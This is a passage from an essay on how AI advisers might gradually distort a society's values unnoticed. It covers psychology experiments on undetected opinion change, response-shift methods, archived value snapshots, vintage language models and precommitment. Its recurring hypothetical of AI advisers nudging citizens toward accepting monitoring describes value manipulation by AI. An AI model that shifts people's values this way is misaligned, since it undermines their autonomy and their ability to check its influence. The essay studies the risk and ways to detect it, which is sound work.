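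Recovery probably depends on what the influence changed. People who have come to value privacy too little, but still enjoy hearing from those who disagree, may correct themselves. One reader of a later post by Dai suggested that sound principles of learning could remove errors faster than new ones appeared. But Dai's list of likely distortions included a lack of interest in opposing arguments, a preference for flattering advisers, and admiration for moral certainty, all of which would make other distortions hard to correct.

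In a more recent comment, Wei Dai adds that the hoped-for breakthrough in metaphilosophy would have to be so convincing that everyone agrees with it. Universal agreement would help people act together, but if shared corruption were still possible, they would need evidence other than their agreement to show that the method was right.

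## Evidence that people do not notice their own judgment shifting

The case against relying on people's approval depends on their not noticing when their own judgment shifts. If they usually did notice, the citizens who came to approve of monitoring could tell us that their judgment had shifted, and we could discount their approval. For more than fifty years, psychologists have tested whether people notice such shifts, mostly with students and mostly over hours or weeks.

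A person's answers can change because her values, her standard of judgment, or her memory has changed. In the monitoring case, a citizen's values have changed if she cares less about privacy than she used to. Her standard has changed if she cares as much as ever but counts more of her neighbors' remarks as threatening. Her memory has changed if she opposed monitoring for years but now remembers always having supported it. There is good evidence that people can miss changes in their standards and memories, but much less evidence about changes in their values.

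### Old opinions remembered as the new ones

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can observe their own thinking, describes a striking experiment on memory by Goethals and Reckman (1973). They asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three and added a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much more favorable to it, and most of those who had supported it turned against it.

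The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, adding that they still had the questionnaires and would check. A control group recalled its answers accurately, but the persuaded students did not. On average, those who had started out in favor of busing remembered having been against it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered being. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had broadened their awareness or supported what they already thought.

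This is direct evidence that the students' memories changed. Their opinions about busing changed too, but that may have been because they had new beliefs about its effects, so we can't tell whether anyone came to care less about integration. We also don't know how long the new opinions lasted.

People can misremember their old opinions even when no opponent has persuaded them to change. Bem and McConnell (1970) had people write an essay against their own view with little outside reason to do so, a standard procedure that tends to move the writer's opinion towards the essay's. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers reported their new opinion as the old one, while control participants remembered theirs correctly.

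People may not recognise an influence on them even when somebody points it out. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some volunteers took a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations and trembling, which are common effects of electric shocks. They then tolerated four times as much current as volunteers who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 pill-takers interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

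Twelve people is a small group, and the theory about the pill may have been wrong. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that something in the experimenters' treatment must have made the difference, and the participants didn't mention it. Citizens who learned that the advisers slightly favored safety might similarly agree that this had probably influenced other people.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately what influenced them when the cause is noticeable and seems a plausible explanation. A man who came to support monitoring after his daughter's murder could probably say why. People would find it much harder to identify the influence of a slight bias spread over thousands of conversations about work and family quarrels.

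### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to change people's apparent answers without persuading them of anything. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

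The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements onto the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The participants' ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two reversed ones.

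Participants corrected slightly less than half the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. They often gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected. The reversals they missed were sizable, moving their apparent opinion by 4.4 points on average. Even when the original answer was at one end of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

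This shows that people can fail to remember or recognise their own views, and can readily justify whatever views they seem to have. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Some participants may have trusted the page over their memory, since people do misread surveys, and those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the question. The researchers tried to make corrections easy and later gave participants several chances to say that something had seemed wrong, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain most of the result. Still, most participants believed a false record of their own opinions at least once, so anyone who keeps an archive of past values would have to protect it from similar tampering.

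People were better at noticing reversals where they had stronger views. They caught more reversals of answers near the ends of the scale, and politically active participants were better at catching reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. This fits a wider pattern in the research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), where making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preferences were weak or uncertain.

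Some evidence suggests that a swapped answer can affect what people want. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that researchers have replicated the basic effect in several domains, and that people sometimes like an option more within seconds of being told that they chose it. This is a change in preference, but a change observed within seconds is weak evidence of a change in lasting values.

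People may sometimes have no settled opinion to forget. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people's ethical judgments of the same treatments can reverse when researchers ask about them differently, and concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. An apparent change in values between two surveys may therefore come from a change in the questions.

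### When bad examples become rare

People's standards can also shift when nobody is arguing with them or tricking them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments on people. Several hundred other people had already rated the proposals. Some were harmless, such as asking volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. Others were doubtful, such as giving volunteers a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. The worst were plainly unethical, such as asking volunteers to lick frozen human feces.

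At the start, a third of the proposals each student saw were unethical. That share stayed the same for half the students and fell in stages to about 4% for the others. By the end, the second group was rejecting doubtful proposals more often than it had at the start, while the first group was not.

The students' standard of judgment changed. They seem to have judged each proposal partly by comparison with the others they had recently seen. The result gives no evidence that they came to care more about the volunteers.

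Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when students looked for threatening faces and for blue dots among purple ones. In the dot experiments, they tried to prevent it by warning some students that blue dots would become rarer and telling others to keep their standard constant, and they paid some of the second group for doing so. The standard moved anyway, so the students either couldn't detect the shift or couldn't correct it. When the researchers made blue dots more common, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

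If monitoring reduced violence at home, people might begin to count shouting as abuse and conclude that they needed monitoring as much as ever. Levari and colleagues did not test whether the reverse effect also applies to moral judgments, but if it does, frequent intrusions into private life could make each new one seem less serious. Neither shift is necessarily a corruption. A broader idea of abuse may be a moral advance, and Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansions are good or bad.

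Later work supports the basic effect but limits how far we can generalise it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colors. In a further experiment, people rated how similar the colors looked without naming them, and their ratings also depended on which colors were common. This suggests the effect involves more than a change in how people use words.

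However, Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which is odd if the effect is a general feature of how people categorize things. They also describe later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers also widened the range of the rare category. It is still unclear whether the new standard lasts or fades once people see a different mix of examples.

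An AI system could make the opposite mistake. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. In a test where that category was rare, the network missed 39% of its members and rarely put anything else in that category. We can infer little about modern chatbots from such a simple network, but the result suggests that replacing human judges with AI could reduce false alarms but increase missed cases, and that we would have to test the AI judges too.

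### Asking the same question twice

An obvious way to check whether people's standards have shifted is to ask them the same question again, but people are so inconsistent that a real shift can be hard to see. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times, though they had not been told it would be.

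The repeated idea's rating rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence of a general drift, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. The study shows more clearly that individual researchers were inconsistent. One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points for Zhang and colleagues to be confident that the change was real. Averages over many people can reveal much smaller shifts, so we might be able to detect drift in a society without being able to tell which of its members had drifted.

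The participants' priorities seemed steadier than their ratings. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much originality, clarity, feasibility and other qualities contributed to each overall score, and found no significant change in these weights. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a change in values, and at most slight evidence of a change in standards. It can't show that AI caused any change in standards, because every participant rated AI-generated ideas. Participants may instead have become more familiar with the scales or read something relevant between the two sessions.

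Zhang and colleagues also used the repeated idea to check whether an AI system had chosen better ideas. They had adjusted the system to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score of the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by more. The apparent improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for that rise, so a developer who measured only approval would have seen an improvement where there was none.

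Zhang and colleagues also cite Glickman and Sharot (2025) on how feedback loops between people and AI systems alter perceptual, emotional and social judgments. A change in how someone reads a face or estimates another person's ability could influence their moral decisions, but it isn't in itself a change in what they value.

The two-week shift in moral judgments that Teng and colleagues found is still the closest experimental evidence of a value change caused by AI. Rahman and colleagues measured a much briefer shift. The two teams used different conversations and measured different things, so the results don't conflict, but they don't give us a good estimate of how long such effects usually last. Two weeks is also short compared with the decades over which people normally hold their values.

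### Moral advice in real conversations

Experiments can't measure how often people hand over their moral judgment to an AI system in ordinary life. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure this in the conversations with Claude described earlier. They call a value judgment distorted if it doesn't reflect the person's own deeper values. Transcripts rarely reveal those values, so the researchers graded each conversation's potential for distortion by how far the user relied on the AI's moral judgment.

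A user who occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on a moral question counted as mild. Users counted as moderate if they regularly treated it as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they were a good person. They counted as severe if they systematically handed over their moral judgment, and such users might say they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. Another AI model assigned the grades, and more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test because there are only four levels, including "none".

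Severe cases were rare, but they made up more than one in ten thousand conversations. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, often about a partner or someone else in their lives, and they rarely disagreed with the answer. These users were delegating judgments, but their values may not have changed. For example, someone might ask Claude whether a boyfriend is selfish and get an answer that fits their own values.

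Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments. They warn that finding none is not reassuring, because their method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

The users' ratings have a similar weakness, because they are least useful for finding changes that nobody notices. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to ones in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions, but those signs often included regret, and people gave poor ratings when they had noticed that something was wrong.

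### What the researchers had that the participants lacked

The experimenters could detect these errors because they had records or comparison groups that the influence had not affected. Goethals and Reckman had the original questionnaires. Hall and colleagues had the slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard. Levari and colleagues had ratings collected before the experiment and a group of students for whom nothing had changed. With neither the questionnaires nor a control group, Goethals and Reckman would have had only the word of students who sincerely believed they had always held their new opinions.

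The participants also went home afterwards to parents and friends who had not been in the experiment. No experiment has corrupted the judgment of a whole society, and it is hard to know how well results from individuals apply to one. Over thirty years, people would have much more time to recover from a bad argument than they would in an afternoon in a laboratory, but the advisers would also have much more time to repeat it. And if everyone had changed, fewer of people's friends could remind them of what they used to think.

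The questionnaires showed that the students had false memories, but not whether their new opinions were worse. In the monitoring case, if most of today's supporters remember always having approved, the survey from thirty years earlier could likewise show that many of them are mistaken.

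## Archived snapshots of earlier values

Goethals and Reckman's questionnaires were a small archived snapshot, but they were enough to expose a false memory about busing. A record that short would be much less useful for working out why a society had stopped minding surveillance of its private conversations.

### What to record

Suppose a research institute in the monitoring case had taken a snapshot just before the advisers arrived. It would surely include the survey question behind the 20% figure. But people answering the first survey might have taken "monitoring" to mean a policeman with headphones, while people answering thirty years later might have pictured an automatic system that alerts someone only when it detects a scream.

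Verdicts on concrete cases are less likely to change in meaning. The institute could describe a couple who argue loudly but have never hit each other, and a device in their kitchen that records the arguments and keeps the recordings for a year. It could then ask whether the police should be able to listen, and whether it would matter if the couple had a baby. Each description should state the facts people would otherwise guess at, such as that no recording ever leaks. If verdicts later change, new beliefs about leaks can't explain it, and a change in values becomes more likely.

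The snapshot also needs to include people's reasons. One woman might oppose the device because she expects hackers to steal the recordings, and another because couples need somewhere to say things they don't mean. Better security would answer only the first objection. If people later approve of the device and nobody can say what became of the second objection, they may have forgotten it without answering it.

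The record should also include disagreements. The 20% who approved of monitoring at the start had arguments, perhaps about beaten spouses whom nobody could hear. If evidence about abuse accumulated and the majority came to accept those arguments, that would look more like learning than if it came to approve of monitoring for reasons that nobody had offered before the advisers did.

The most useful entries may be those in which people said what would change their minds. An opponent of monitoring might have written that she would accept it if it halved the number of children killed at home and if ten years passed without an arrest for a political remark. Investigators could check both conditions. If approval rose to 80% while deaths stayed flat, something other than the evidence she asked for must have persuaded people. This would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove corruption,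 because people are poor at foreseeing what will persuade them, and nobody has thought of some good arguments yet. For example, many slaveholders in 1780 would probably have said that nothing could change their minds.

### Keeping it unaltered

Participants in Hall and colleagues' study often missed changes to answers they had given minutes earlier, and people reading their grandparents' answers would be even less likely to notice a substitution.

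*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes one way to fix the contents of a large archive. Kocur collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, froze the collection in August 2026, and published a list of every file along with reports on what later processing removed. An archivist could add a cryptographic hash for each file, a short string computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one letter. Hashes can't restore altered files, so several institutions that don't trust one another should also hold full copies.

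These measures protect only what reaches the archive. Before the freeze, Kocur's software had already dropped lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic. Those lines contained about half of all the digits, so tables and price lists are less complete in the collection than in the original books. That hardly matters for a study of values, but a filter that dropped badly spelled letters would remove evidence of the values of people with little schooling. It is safer to keep the raw text alongside the cleaned version.

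### Has the value changed, or the yardstick?

Thirty years later, investigators would ask people about the same cases in the same words, before showing them the archived answers. If the new answers differed from the archived ones, the investigators would still have to work out what had changed.

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change. In alpha change, the thing measured rises or falls while the scale stays the same. In beta change, people keep the same concept but recalibrate the scale. In gamma change, they come to understand the concept differently. Suppose the average answer to "How much does privacy matter to you?" falls from 8 to 5 out of 10. People may care less about privacy (alpha). They may care as much as before but now reserve an 8 for extreme cases such as hermits (beta). Or they may now think of privacy as protection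 from burglars and former partners, so that an automatic listening system no longer seems relevant to it (gamma).

Researchers who measure patients' quality of life have studied this problem for decades and call it response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term to a puzzle that Howard and colleagues reported in 1979. After a course designed to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, yet in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants had acquired a stricter idea of what counts as dogmatic. Vanier and colleagues give a similar example of a man who rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, he rates the same back pain 3.

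A later account by Sprangers and Schwartz includes recalibration and reconceptualization, which correspond to beta and gamma change, and adds reprioritization, a change in how much the parts of a good life matter to someone. After a car crash leaves someone permanently injured, for example, their friendships may come to matter more to them than their physical abilities. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked may have to correct for reprioritization, but someone looking for value change is trying to detect it. If a citizen used to put privacy above safety and now does the reverse, a statistical correction that removed every kind of response shift would also remove the evidence of that change.

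Most of this research concerns people's ratings of their own health. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* proposes extending the concept to any subjective evaluation that requires personal criteria, including judgments of other people or works of art. Moral judgments would presumably qualify, though researchers have tested the methods on them much less.

### The then-test

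Howard and colleagues proposed a remedy called the then-test. People rate themselves before and after the course, and immediately after the second rating they also rate how they were before the course. Since they use the same standard for the last two ratings, the difference between them should show the real change. The difference between the original and retrospective ratings should show how much their standard changed.

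*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that used this and other methods. Researchers found some response shift in 130 of the studies, but they detected only 16% of the 4,868 individual effects they tested for. Recalibration effects were typically small, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The studies followed patients through an illness or treatment, so we can learn little from them about how far a society's standards might move in thirty years.

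The then-test also relies on memory, and Vanier and colleagues list faulty recall as a rival explanation for its results. People often seem to reconstruct an earlier state by starting from their present one and judging whether they have probably changed. Citizens who believe they have always approved of monitoring would report their current attitude as their past one too, and the test would wrongly show that their values had stayed the same and only the standard they used to rate them had changed.

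Statistical methods avoid the need for recall. Researchers look at how answers to many questions relate to each other, and if the answers to one question drift away from the rest, they suspect that people's standard for that question has changed. But *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* points out that if standards shift equally on every question, the analysis treats the shift as a real change in the patients. An adviser that slightly altered people's standards on every subject could produce this kind of uniform shift.

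### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Because the descriptions stay fixed, a change in someone's ratings of them suggests that the person now uses the scale differently.

Suppose the institute asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they and three imaginary people value private conversation. Anna doesn't mind who listens to her. Ben would let the police listen if a judge approved. Clara would refuse any recording, even to catch a burglar. The institute then records only where each person's self-rating falls relative to their ratings of the three characters. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains that three vignettes give seven possible positions: below Anna (1), level with her (2), between Anna and Ben (3), level with Ben (4), between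 Ben and Clara (5), level with Clara (6), and above her (7).

| Respondent | Anna | Ben | Clara | Self | Adjusted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, at the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Maria, thirty years later | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Paul, at the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Paul, thirty years later | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Maria used to place herself between Ben and Clara, and now she places herself between Anna and Ben, so she has become less attached to privacy. A survey of raw scores would miss this change because her yardstick has moved too, and she gives herself a 3 both times. Now that most people accept monitoring, a man who insists on a judge's approval looks unusually private. Paul places himself between Ben and Clara both times, so his attachment to privacy hasn't changed. His raw score rises from 3 to 4 only because his yardstick has moved.

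The adjustment depends on two assumptions, which *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* takes from Gary King and colleagues, who developed the method. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each description as showing the same level of the trait. Maria would break the second assumption if "a judge approved" once made her think of a careful hearing and now makes her think of a computer's instant reply.

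Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of older adults in eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them. A society may differ as much from itself thirty years earlier as one country does from another. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes one of the first attempts to follow patients over time with vignettes. The researchers came to question the method's reliability, partly because meeting one assumption can make the other harder to meet. Detailed descriptions are harder to misunderstand, but they make the character less like the respondent, who may then judge the character by a different standard.

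I would still rather have the vignettes than raw scores alone, and they take little effort to include. But the institute has to write them and collect the first ratings before the advisers arrive, because nobody can record Maria's original view of Ben afterwards.

### Models that can answer new questions

Even a good snapshot contains answers only to the questions somebody thought to ask. If engineers later invent an earpiece that starts recording when its wearer's pulse suggests fear, the archive won't show what people would have thought of it. People who were alive when the snapshot was taken could still judge the earpiece, but their values may have changed since then.

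A vintage language model might help. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released one called talkie (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. A family like this could help investigators work out whether a value changed and when.

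In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 British and American adults to talk either to one such model, talkie, or to a current model, and to predict how it would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. This perceived gap disappeared among those who talked to talkie, moving from −0.80 to 0.07 on a seven-point scale, but barely changed in the other group.

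The result shows that a vintage model can change what people think of the past, but not that their new opinion is more accurate. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to the model can't establish what people in 1930 believed. The shift came entirely from lower ratings of the past, with no change in ratings of the present. A snapshot that makes earlier people look worse could reassure citizens about a change they ought to examine, so investigators should treat the model as a possible influence on its users as well as a source of evidence.

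A fair comparison is also hard to find. If talkie and a current chatbot give different answers about monitoring, the cause might be the dates of their training text, their size, their style or how they were trained to converse. Levine and colleagues removed some of these differences by building a "modern twin" with the same design as talkie and training it on web pages. But web pages differ from old books and newspapers in more than their date.

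### How the present gets into a vintage model

A vintage model is useful as an independent check only if later influences have not reached it. Talkie's developers have been unusually open about three ways such influences reached their model.

Later text can leak into the training data. A library may misdate a modern document, or an old novel may carry a recent introduction. Levine and colleagues wrote software to filter out anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found similar leaks in TypewriterLM. They traced a mention of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that the library had catalogued by its starting date, before 1913, although it continued long afterwards.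 Kocur also found that catalogue dates could not be trusted, because checking them flagged none of 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions.

The leaks look small in tests of factual knowledge. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie showed knowledge of at most 0.9% of 1,025 events from after its cutoff, compared with up to 53% of earlier events. But an attitude from 1965 about obedience or privacy is harder to recognise as later material than a reference to the United Nations, because it contains nothing that shows its date. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss later social values, which researchers can find only by eliciting particular answers and judging them.

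Transcription can also contaminate a snapshot. All of talkie's training data began on paper, and the older software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on this software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. These errors are fewer but harder to notice, which makes them more dangerous for a snapshot than the older software's obvious ones. Levine and colleagues are now developing their own transcription system for historical documents.

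Present-day influence can also enter the model when developers teach it to converse. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce the kind it preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie had become more helpful by Claude's standard, but this is no evidence that it had become more faithful to 1930. Levine and colleagues accept that this training makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and report that the smaller version spoke in lists like those on modern websites afterwards. In the monitoring case, the equivalent mistake would be to let the advisers grade the snapshot that people meant to use to check them.

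Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by restricting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a few function words such as "the". Even so, Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a language model chose which answers to keep. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges.

### How well the models represent the past

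*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write and reason as people did between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. Each question specifies a context, since people in 1876 disagreed with one another about as much as people do now. One asks the model to say, as a particular Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922, how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The historian's actual answer was that Indians had taken the initiative themselves, well before Macaulay's memorandum. A model that gave the colonial government's view would be wrong, even though that view also belongs to the period.

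None of the models Underwood and colleagues tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way. On questions that required a passage of writing, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The conversational version of talkie scored 32.9. Talkie did better when the researchers skipped the conversation and measured the probability each model assigned to the genuine answer relative to wrong or anachronistic ones. Its basic version ranked first on that measure, though it assigned the genuine answer the highest probability on only about a quarter of the writing questions.

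Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more, rather than from models that know less. Asking a strong modern model to play someone from the past could work well for students of history, but it is a flawed check on shared corruption because the model learned from the same society whose values are in question. Its errors may also be biased in one direction. Underwood and colleagues noticed that current models exaggerate whatever departs from today's norms, for example by making female characters too pious. If the same tendency affected questions about monitoring, the model would make earlier people sound more fanatical about privacy than they were, and easier to dismiss.

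The scores depend partly on present-day judges, because Claude models compared the answers. Underwood and colleagues limited the problem by giving the judge real historical answers as a guide and checking its rankings against those of six people. But those people also live in the present, and the texts are the only evidence from the period.

### Who is missing from the archive

Published writing mostly comes from people with education, money and permission to publish. Underwood and colleagues point out that a test drawn from such writing can't represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from a collection of books in Harvard's libraries. In *TIMECAPSULE*, which describes a model of Victorian English, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) counted five masculine pronouns for every feminine one in their 136,302 documents.

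An archive of books could mislead investigators in the monitoring case. Before the advisers arrived, novelists and lawyers wrote eloquently about the privacy of the home, but a child whose father beat her there probably published nothing. The archive would therefore make the old attachment to privacy look wiser and more widely shared than it was, and make the later approval of monitoring look more like a loss.

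Someone making a snapshot today can do much better than a historian studying 1930, by interviewing people chosen at random, including those who would never write anything down. But people may hide their real opinions from an interviewer, especially about what happens at home. Collecting some answers anonymously would help.

### Old words and new readers

The influence that changed people's values may also have changed how they read even a complete and unaltered record. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports an early example from 2021, in which GPT-3, a language model long since replaced, summarised texts from several cultures. One was an Australian law that calls gun ownership a privilege, conditional on public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this value reasonably well, but one warned that the government would confiscate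 all firearms and urged readers to have their representatives vote against the bill. In another text, Simone de Beauvoir criticises men who want a woman to resist before she submits. Only three of nine summaries preserved the criticism, and one turned the passage into advice that women find nice men boring.

Johnson and colleagues deliberately picked texts that conflicted with common American values and ran each one only a few times, so we can't infer how often such reversals happen in general. The values in United Nations documents changed less, perhaps because the drafters had already written for readers from many cultures.

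Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but they still alter meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) tested three recent models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and they tended to push different essays in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One grammar edit changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". An archivist who used such a tool to tidy thousands of old interviews could introduce a consistent bias without noticing any single error.

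Human experts can misread the past too. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two English scholars genuine Victorian passages and imitations by their model. Each scholar mistook 40% to 50% of the genuine passages for machine writing. One rejected a passage by Dickens because of the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he associated with online shopping in the 1990s. With only two readers, the percentages mean little, but the Dickens mistake shows how later experience can make an authentic record look false.

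The institute could prepare for this by testing its future readers. Alongside the interviews, it could archive questions about what the interviews mean, with answers from people of the time. For example, would the speaker count a neighbour's overhearing as "listening in", and does "safety" include safety from the police? Human or AI readers who failed the test thirty years later would know not to trust their interpretation of the rest. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a reader might understand every word and still give too little weight to a reason that once seemed decisive.

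### Which of the two has gone wrong?

If comparing current values with archived snapshots works, investigators will know that people's values have changed, roughly by how much, and perhaps which reasons they dropped, but not whether the change was for the worse. They can check whether the change meets conditions that earlier people stated, but how much authority those people's wishes should have over later decisions is a separate question.

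Metrologists had a similar problem with the kilogram. From 1889 until 2019, it was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. Over a century, most of the cylinder's official copies became heavier relative to it, typically by around 50 micrograms. Weighing them against each other again could not show whether the original had lost mass, the copies had gained it, or both had changed. Metrologists eventually redefined the kilogram using the Planck constant, a constant of nature that laboratories can use without referring to any cylinder. Comparing an archive of values with the people who now disagree with it raises the same problem, but there is no agreed constant to check them against.

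## Ulysses contracts and the authority of earlier values

One way to settle a disagreement between the people in an archive and the people now reading it is to let the earlier group decide in advance. Before the advisers arrived, the society in the monitoring case could have passed a law that made monitoring hard to introduce, whatever later voters thought. Such a law would be a Ulysses contract. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs to be untied.

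### What counts as precommitment

The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, which means making one decision now to make another more likely later. Elster added conditions that exclude some similar cases. Suppose a woman wants to stop gambling. If she merely resolves to stop, she has not precommitted herself, because she has changed nothing outside her own mind. If she leaves her bank card at home by accident, she may gamble less, but she did not arrange it. If she signs a form that obliges the casino to turn her away for a year, she has precommitted herself. The form removes an option, and signing it in advance is easier than leaving the roulette table would be.

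A precommitment need not make the act impossible. Elster counted telling friends about a plan to give up smoking as a precommitment, because the smoker can then no longer smoke without hearing their sarcastic remarks. He thought physical barriers were usually impractical or too burdensome. Laws are closer to telling friends than to the ropes that bound Ulysses, because a parliament can repeal or break them if it accepts the consequences.

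Elster also objected to judging such arrangements by whether people are grateful later. One proposed limit on parents' power is that the child must eventually agree that the parents were right. Elster argued that parents could extend almost any scheme of education until the child agreed. Similarly, a society could bind its descendants to its own values and raise them to be glad of it, but their gladness would not show that the values were good.

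### Why Ulysses's own case is easy

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, describes asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, the crew have good reasons to trust the one who gave the original order. Ulysses foresees what the song will do to him because the goddess Circe has told him about it. The effect will end once the ship is out of earshot, and the crew, who can't hear the song, can recognise that something is wrong with him. Spinoza, in a passage that Elster quotes in his own *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), notes that Ulysses thanked his men afterwards. His thanks are good evidence that they were right to refuse him, because he had recovered by then.

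Shared corruption removes most of the conditions that justify a Ulysses contract. A value change is lasting, so people may never return to their earlier values and be glad they were restrained. The people who are supposed to enforce the contract have changed too, so none of them recognises that anything is wrong. Some foresight may survive, since a society can expect AI advisers to change people's values somehow. But Ulysses knew that the song killed sailors, whereas this society wouldn't know whether its values were going to get worse or better.

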